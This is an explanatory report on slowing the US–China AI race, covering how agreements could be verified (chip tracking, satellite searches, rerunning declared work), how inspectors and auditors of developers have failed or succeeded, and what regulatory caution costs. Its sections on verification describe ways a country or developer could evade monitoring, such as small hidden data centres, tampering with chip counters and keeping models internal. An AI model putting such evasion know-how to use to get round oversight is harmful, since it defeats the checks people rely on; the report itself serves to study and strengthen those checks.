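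According to Abiri, the argument against rules works only if a lead lasts, if rules seriously slow developers down, and if being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He rejects all three claims, and thinks it foolish to trade lasting protection for an advantage that disappears within months. Supporters of racing could answer that a short lead is a reason to move faster, particularly if AI that builds AI makes even a few months decisive. That answer is weaker when the follower learns from the leader's models, because the leader's faster progress then speeds up the follower too.

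### The race at home

Public rankings are enough to show that the American companies are close to each other. On Epoch AI's capabilities index at the end of 2025, Google's best model scored 154, OpenAI's 152 and Anthropic's 150, with overlapping ranges of uncertainty. The best Chinese models scored about 145. In the programming ranking of July 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI by only 13 points, 1,631 to 1,618.

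When an American developer gives its testers days instead of months, the competitor most likely to take its customers that month is another American company. The US government could slow that race by law without an agreement with China, as long as the American lead lasted. A single six-week delay would use up little of that lead, but delays to every model would add up. If both countries produced a new generation of models every six months, and Amodei's proposed wait added three months to each American one, a seven-month lead would shrink to four months after one generation and one month after two, then disappear during the third. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers still depended on learning from American models, because they would have to wait too.

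## Can one side check that the other is holding back?

If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development and one of them cheated, it could take the lead before the other noticed, because only a few months separate them. American and Soviet negotiators also worried about secret cheating, so they mostly set limits on things each side could check, even when something else was more dangerous.

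### Explosions that looked like earthquakes

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. They concluded that about 180 monitoring stations could recognise most underground explosions of 5 kilotons or more. American tests that autumn showed that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that a country could cheat by setting off a bomb in a huge cavern, which would muffle the explosion.

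The surest way to settle a doubtful case was to send inspectors to the site. The United States asked for 20 inspections a year and had come down to 7 by early 1963. Khrushchev, who thought the inspectors would be spies, would not accept more than 3. That summer the negotiators gave up and left underground tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which has no inspections.

Better instruments later made more agreements possible. In 1974 the two countries agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, but many Americans doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough, and the treaty went unratified. In 1988 each side took its equipment to the other's test site and measured an explosion there, and the treaty came into force two years later. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites this joint experiment as a model for AI. Amodo, the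 engineering firm that wrote the paper, builds verification equipment and so has an interest in the comparison, but the experiment helped two rivals agree on what their instruments could show.

### Silos, factories and nuclear fuel

By 1972 both sides had satellites that could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction. SALT I froze the number of launchers but not warheads, because analysts could count only the launchers in the photographs. In 1983 American analysts also found a serious violation of the ABM Treaty in satellite photographs, a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the Soviet Union, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

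The INF Treaty of 1987 covered missiles that could move by truck, so photographs were not enough to check compliance. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. The American inspectors still had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they measured the neutrons coming from the missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent measurement, because experts do not agree on any way to look inside a model and show what it will do.

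Inspectors can also miss a violation because they are measuring the right thing in the wrong place. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check the nuclear material it declared, which was in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium, partly with a method used in the Manhattan Project. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, the site they had been visiting for years.

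In 1997 the agency introduced stricter rules, called the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare more of their nuclear activities. They must also let inspectors visit other places at short notice and take dust samples, which can reveal secret work. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a weapons laboratory can be small. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons, which it thought had little military value, so it did not insist on inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

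The secret Soviet programme that followed employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. They learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

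Governments spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the result in 2001. It argued that the inspections would miss cheats and expose American biotechnology companies' secrets, objections that AI companies could also make.

### What inspectors could count in AI

Advanced chips are the best candidate for monitoring, because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, three companies make the memory those chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the chips. Inspectors could record every new chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre.

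Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Analysts can also search for data centres in satellite images. In one test, a program built to do this found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit), but missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment much like a hospital's, and 100 of the chips fit in a shipping container.

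Whether a small hidden site matters depends on what the treaty allows. Proposed limits on the computing used to train one model range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If an H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for training, a hidden site would reach those limits in the following times:

| H100s at the hidden site | Could satellites find it? | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
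|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very probably | 10 months | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably, unless its owner disguised it | 8 years | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 79 years | 1 month |
| 100 | No | 790 years | 10 months |

A country that wanted to exceed the higher limit within a year would need a site that is hard to hide. But the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), which the United States and China would lead, uses the lower limit. A violator with 1,000 chips could exceed that limit in a month. Any limit would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms produce the same abilities with less computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking chips instead of searching for buildings.

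Knowing where a data centre is does not show what it is computing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools.

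*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what those tools might be. A developer would declare what its chips had done, and devices on the cables between the chips would record the data that passed through. Inspectors would repeat parts of the declared work on a separate computer that both sides trusted and see whether the results matched. They would use power meters to check whether the declared work accounted for all the computing.

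If a developer lied about 1% of the steps in its work, inspectors who repeated 300 randomly chosen steps would catch it about 95% of the time. At that detection rate, a penalty of about 16 would be enough to deter cheating in the two-developer game, compared with 30 if inspectors caught only half of all cheats.

As Lawfare explains, cryptography can let a developer run an agreed test on private data and prove the result without revealing the data. The developer would therefore not have to show its model to its rival. But both sides would have to trust the equipment, and China might suspect that an American chip contains a back door.

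### Better algorithms, hidden models and AI researchers

Better algorithms are much harder to police than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these advances with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, too few for anyone to find reliably. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test them.

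Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on some kinds of AI research, including interviews, search warrants, sting operations and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects for the financial crimes they report, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Whistleblowers are most useful when many people know the secret. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 500 people know, someone will almost certainly report it that year, but if only 20 know, the chance falls to 18%. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people need to know. A police state can also keep even a very large project secret for years, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

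AI systems that do research are harder to find than human researchers because anyone with the files can copy them, and small models run on ordinary computers. But Scher thinks inspectors have one advantage, because constantly monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring people.

A developer can also finish a model and keep it for internal use, which gives it time to build a lead before its rival responds. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh, pacing was worth 0.40 to each company and open racing was worth 0.34. If the danger is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, a secret racer gets 0.34 under their formula if its rival notices at once and 0.42 if its rival never notices. A company therefore gains from cheating only if its rival takes long enough to notice. This delay matters only in the middle range of danger, where companies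 might either race or pace.

Military AI may be the hardest case. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military systems are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how this would work. A country could break such a promise by changing a weapon's software, which satellites would not detect.

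### How ready the methods are

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited progress on checking AI weapons in that time. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine simpler ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think governments could introduce all of these in about a year.

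| Method | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Large data centres | In use |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Usable now, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Checks on exported chips | Smuggling and forbidden users | About a year away, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
| Devices attached to chips | Work that a developer did not declare | Small trials under way |
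| Meters built into chips | How much computing each chip has done | No working prototype; 5.5 to 8 years from wide use, on estimates that Ansari cites |

Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and the chip's owner might be able to tamper with them.

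Amodo is building a trial system that reruns declared work on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. The think tank IFP wants the US government and industry to build an entire data centre that outsiders can verify.

Chinese researchers are interested too. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong) recommends records that a developer cannot secretly alter. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust.

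Five years is a long time when Amodei is warning of a disaster within 6 to 12 months. An agreement in the next year or two would have to rely on spies, satellites, whistleblowers and chip records. These could probably expose a very large secret training run, so a limit on the largest runs is the most realistic place to start. They would be much less likely to expose secret research or a model used only inside the company.

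### What a government can demand at home

A government can demand records from a company in its own country, question the company's staff under oath and punish anyone who lies. It can also ask cloud providers for their billing records, which already show how many chips each customer uses and for how long. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Ansari thinks it showed that such reporting is practical.

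Governments have made little use of this power to check what companies tell them. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report how much computing they use, with no independent technical way to check the figures. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

Volkswagen's diesel cars show why outside checks matter, even where testing is compulsory. From 2009 the company sold cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers in West Virginia exposed the problem by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen confessed in 2015 after regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models, a kind of leverage that no government has over a foreign rival.

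A disclosure law could also help companies keep to a similar pace. If developers had to report new internal models promptly, a company that secretly sped up would have less time to build a lead. IFP wants Congress to require more openness about automated AI research and to protect whistleblowers.

Such a law would also help with an international agreement, because Washington cannot assure Beijing that American companies are holding back unless it knows what they are doing. Beijing would still want its own evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how each government would check that the other was enforcing the rules on its own companies.

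## Who inspects the developers, and who pays the inspectors?

Laws can force a developer to open its records, but someone still has to read them and object to what is wrong. As of late 2026, most plans for AI give this job to outside inspectors modelled on bank supervisors and company auditors. In several of the worst financial failures, supervisors or auditors had seen the problem but kept quiet to stay on good terms with the company or keep its fees, or they spoke up and nothing happened.

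### Supervisors inside the banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has long kept teams of supervisors at the largest Wall Street banks. After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why the supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed about two dozen people at the New York Fed in 2009. They described supervisors who deferred to the banks, feared contradicting their own bosses, and spent so long seeking agreement that their warnings were weakened. One employee reported seeing colleagues won over by a bank within three weeks of starting the job. This didn't require bribery, because a supervisor who sees the same bankers every day relies on them for information and would rather not annoy them.

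Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up. In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and sent her to Goldman Sachs, where she secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. In one, supervisors discuss a deal that helped the Spanish bank Santander look better capitalised to European regulators. A senior supervisor called the deal "legal but shady". His team questioned Goldman about it, then worried that they had been too aggressive, and the deal stood. Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change that finding and fired her when she refused, seven months into the job. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts threw out her lawsuit on a point of law.

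A few dozen interviews and one examiner's recordings can't show how common such deference was. Sumit Agarwal and three other economists had better evidence, because a rule makes state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same banks. The federal supervisors were about twice as likely to downgrade a bank. The economists found no sign that state supervisors were seeking jobs at the banks, but the supervisors did seem more lenient when the local economy was weak. A national government that regards its AI developers as champions against China has a similar reason to be lenient.

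Close supervision still seems to do some good. New York Fed economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser studied the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get the most attention from supervisors. They compared them with banks of similar size in districts where larger banks took up the supervisors' time. The closely watched banks made less risky loans and had steadier profits, and they grew just as fast. The comparison is sensible, though the economists were studying their own employer's work.

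Bank supervisors can see almost everything a bank does, but they publish almost none of what they find because American law keeps it confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, and its depositors could not have known about them.

### Inspectors whom the company pays

American banks can sometimes change supervisor by changing the kind of licence they hold. Countrywide, the mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in March 2007. That office was funded by fees from the companies it supervised, and one of them, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue. Senate investigators later found that the office's examiners had recorded more than 500 serious problems at Washington Mutual in five years, but their superiors took hardly any formal action. The office's director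 called the bank "my largest constituent" in an email. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the office two years later.

Credit rating agencies used to charge the investors who read their ratings. Moody's began charging corporate bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

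Issuers were still paying the rating agencies during the mortgage boom. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them. Bad forecasts of house prices partly explain the downgrades, and competition between the agencies may have contributed. An agency that asked an issuer awkward questions also risked losing the fee.

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had even more to lose at the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen's team had permanent offices in Enron's building, and many of Enron's accountants had come from Andersen. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who reviewed difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off the account.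 That November, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by more than $500 million, and in December it went bankrupt. Andersen had shredded documents about its work, and a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and it required the partner in charge of each company's audit to change every five years. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, whereas Enron's managers had in practice controlled the relationship. The act also created an audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which reviews a sample of audits every year. The board is funded by compulsory fees, so no company can punish it by withholding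 payment.

Companies still pay their own auditors, and the results are mixed. In 46% of the audits the board inspected in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board looks for risky audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower. Its inspections do seem to help. Some governments would not let the board inspect accounting firms on their territory, and the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors the board could inspect were more willing to report serious problems at their clients. But KPMG, one of the largest firms, cheated on its inspections by hiring people from the board, who obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors were about to check. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

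The FDA also takes money from the companies it judges. A drug maker pays more than $4 million to submit most new medicines, and company fees cover about two thirds of what the agency spends on regulating drugs. But the company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug, and it can't take its application to a more agreeable regulator. Drug makers have less direct influence through the negotiations they hold with the FDA every five years over its review deadlines. Company money seems to be most dangerous when the company can also take it to a different reviewer.

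### An experiment with 473 factories

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Factories already had to change auditors every few years. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories in 2009 and 2010, and published the results in 2013.

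About half of the factories, chosen at random, went on hiring and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers changed three things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid every auditor the same fee from a central pool. The fee was high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements, which the market price often was not.
- They sent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

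Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke. When the engineers measured for themselves, they found that 59% did. Many auditors had simply written down a figure just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a dirty factory as clean. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year were more honest under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than from who took the job.

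The factories under the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. Honest reports led to cleaner air because the regulator reading them could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, though it generally kept those penalties for extreme cases.

Every factory in the new system got all three changes, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64–35 for a similar system in finance, in which a board would assign a rating agency to each new mortgage security instead of letting the issuer choose. The final law required a study instead, and issuers still choose their own rating agencies.

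### The evaluators at Anthropic

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to report incidents, check that a company keeps its safety commitments, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun giving this kind of access to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

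The terms have improved. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had asked METR to review part of its August report on the risks of its own models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked publication and removed anything it liked, though it removed nothing. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions under the new agreement. Anthropic can still remove information that isn't public.

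METR used its new access to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on this for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

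Outsiders can check only part of this. The published evidence includes Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR includes other developers' models. The difference may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

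Evidence from inside the company might help to settle the matter, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious concern in a race, because a detailed account of how Anthropic works faster would help its rivals do the same, but a company could also use it to justify hiding almost anything. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed important evidence that it could not discuss.

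Through this access, the public still learned something it would not otherwise have known. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it put the most likely figure just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

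METR took no payment from Anthropic for this work, apart from free use of its models. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need developers' fees. In this respect it is in a much better position than Arthur Andersen was. But Anthropic chose METR and invited it in, and no law would stop the company from ending the arrangement. METR staff who want to keep working inside the company have a reason to be polite, as the New York Fed's supervisors did.

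Outside evaluators such as METR also have no power to delay a model. An older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, stressed that METR had not meant to present itself as an auditor or as providing meaningful oversight. METR can embarrass a company, which may be enough to influence one that has built its reputation on safety but is much less likely to influence one that hasn't.

Anthropic has written that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Its other evaluators include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm that began as Arthur Andersen's consulting arm. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but in December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations. Accenture therefore earns money when customers trust the model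 it is evaluating, which is the kind of conflict of interest that Sarbanes-Oxley aimed to prevent among auditors.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of protection at each company that trains frontier models:

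1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Banks and other large companies have organised themselves like this for decades. Enron had something close to all four layers. An accounting professor who had been dean of Stanford's business school led its board's audit committee. But Andersen did much of the internal auditing as well as the outside audit, so one firm with $52 million at stake supplied two of the layers. The directors relied on what Andersen told them.

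Trump told reporters that the voluntary accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no dates until the companies met the government's AI task force in early December. The White House published these deadlines on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

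| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance |

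The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor is supposed to apply. Those standards are the company's own, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells audits of AI systems. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could agree a narrow list of questions with a friendly firm, perhaps the one that designed its controls, and then advertise the favourable answer. Another auditor, writing for Federal News Network in *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also wants rules for the profession, partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Both auditors would gain from rules that steer work to established firms. Their complaint is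 still fair, because a factory in Gujarat could choose a cheap auditor who never took a measurement, and nothing in the accord stops an AI developer from doing the same.

The accord's outside auditors compare badly with most of the older inspectors:

| Inspector | Who chooses it | Who pays it | Who sees the findings | Can anyone stop the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve supervisors | The regulator | The regulator | The bank and the regulator | Yes |
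| Arthur Andersen at Enron | Enron | Enron | Investors, who saw a short opinion | Andersen could refuse to approve the accounts |
| Auditors in the Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central pool | The regulator | Yes, the regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's own funds | The public, after Anthropic's cuts | No |
| Auditors under the accord | The developer | The developer | The company's directors; no duty to publish | No |

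### Audits required by law

A law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Developers will not be able to end these audits if their relationship with the auditor deteriorates, as they could under the accord or with METR.

Gujarat's old system was compulsory too, and its auditors mostly reported what the factories wanted. If AI developers can choose their auditors and pay them directly, as companies usually do under audit laws, Illinois may get the same result. The state could instead keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them at random, and pay them from a fund that every developer pays into. The Illinois law resembles those in California and New York, under which developers publish their own safety rules. An auditor who checks a company only against its own rules can report violations but has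 no grounds to object if the rules are weak. Germer (2026), commenting on the proposed federal FRONTIER Act in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, adds that oversight starts too late unless companies keep records as events happen.

Random assignment would be harder for AI than for factories because qualified inspectors are so few. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial in which that one organisation examined internal models from four of the largest developers. Choosing at random among three or four organisations would do little to keep them independent of the companies.

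Repeating the measurements would be harder still. Two engineers who test the same chimney should get about the same reading, which is how the researchers in Gujarat could tell an honest auditor from a dishonest one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI is premature because there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. As the title suggests, a partial remedy is for companies to publish the evidence itself so that many outsiders can argue about what it means. In November, Anthropic removed most of this kind of evidence from METR's work.

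## What does caution cost?

Inspections take time, and if a product is good, people go without its benefits while they wait. Economists have argued about this loss in medicine since the early 1970s.

### The drugs that never arrived

In 1962, Congress required proof that new drugs work. Over the 12 years up to then, companies had introduced an average of 42 drugs a year in the United States that contained a new chemical. Over the next eight years, the average was 16. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, attributed the drop to the law. He estimated that patients lost far more by going without effective drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he also found that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug without making useless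 ones any less common.

Peltzman judged usefulness partly from sales, reasoning that doctors would stop prescribing a new drug once they saw that it didn't work. The FDA's review of older drugs casts doubt on this, because it found that doctors had prescribed many ineffective drugs for years. The FDA argued that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed, and that the decline was mostly in minor ones. Economists who used Britain as a comparison found that drug research became less productive there too, but less sharply than in the United States. The American law therefore probably caused part of the American decline.

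The pharmacologist William Wardell argued in the 1970s that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Its maker soon had to withdraw it from general use because it damaged some patients' eyes. Wardell was wrong about practolol, but similar drugs later proved to save lives after heart attacks, so he was right that delaying this kind of drug would lead to deaths.

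Some critics still think the law did more harm than thalidomide. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who write that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the original disaster. Frances Kelsey had already blocked thalidomide under the older law, but some American mothers had got the drug through experiments, and the new law also controlled such experiments.

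### AIDS and the faster routes

People rarely know that they are waiting for a drug that nobody has developed, but AIDS patients knew what they were waiting for. In October 1988, more than 1,000 protesters led by the activist group ACT UP besieged the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on early evidence, such as blood test results, if it later confirms that patients benefit. In 1996 the agency approved the HIV drug indinavir in 42 days. Drug combinations that included indinavir or similar drugs helped cut American AIDS deaths by nearly half in 1997.

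Some activists had already begun to worry that the FDA was approving drugs too quickly. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, asked the FDA not to approve a similar drug, saquinavir, without a large trial. Earlier approvals had left patients with drugs that nobody knew how best to use.

Early evidence can also be misleading. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes how the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it modestly slowed tumours. A later trial did not show that patients lived longer, and the FDA revoked the approval in 2011. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, stayed on the market for 12 years before the FDA withdrew its approval in 2023.

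### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA began offering some companies a decision within one or two months. The usual time is six to ten months, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA’s Drug Review Process* (2026). Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, estimated that a voucher for one of these fast reviews was worth at least $100 million to a company.

By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months early (McGovern 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). But Reuters found in January that reviewers had postponed decisions on four drugs, including Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield, which they delayed after a patient taking it died. The delays are mildly reassuring because they show that reviewers could still slow down when they saw a problem.

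The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, wants the FDA to end the scheme. In its comments to the agency, CSPI (2026) noted that ten of the 22 drugs belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. It also cited a study of earlier fast routes, which found that drugs approved through them needed 38% more safety changes to their labels than other drugs. Fast-tracked drugs often reach the market after smaller trials, so the shorter review may not be the cause.

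The FDA has reportedly shelved the scheme, though the health department says it is continuing. The first approval under it came in December 2025, so side effects that are rare or slow to develop may not have appeared yet.

### When a review is worth the wait

Suppose a regulator holds every new product for a one-year review. A good product saves 1,000 lives a year, so the delay costs 1,000 lives. A bad product kills 5,000 people before anyone withdraws it. The review catches 80% of bad products, so it saves an average of 4,000 lives for each one. For 100 products, the results are:

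| Bad products | Lives lost by delaying good products | Lives saved by catching bad products |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90,000 | 40,000 |
| 20 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 30 | 70,000 | 120,000 |

If a bad product would kill 5,000 people, the review is worthwhile when more than 20% of products are bad. If it would kill 500,000, the review is worthwhile when more than about 0.25% are bad.

A shorter review may be better even if it misses more bad products. Suppose a six-month review catches only half of them. If a bad product kills 5,000 people, a full-year review is better only when more than 25% of products are bad. If a bad product kills 500,000, the full-year review is better when more than about 0.33% are bad.

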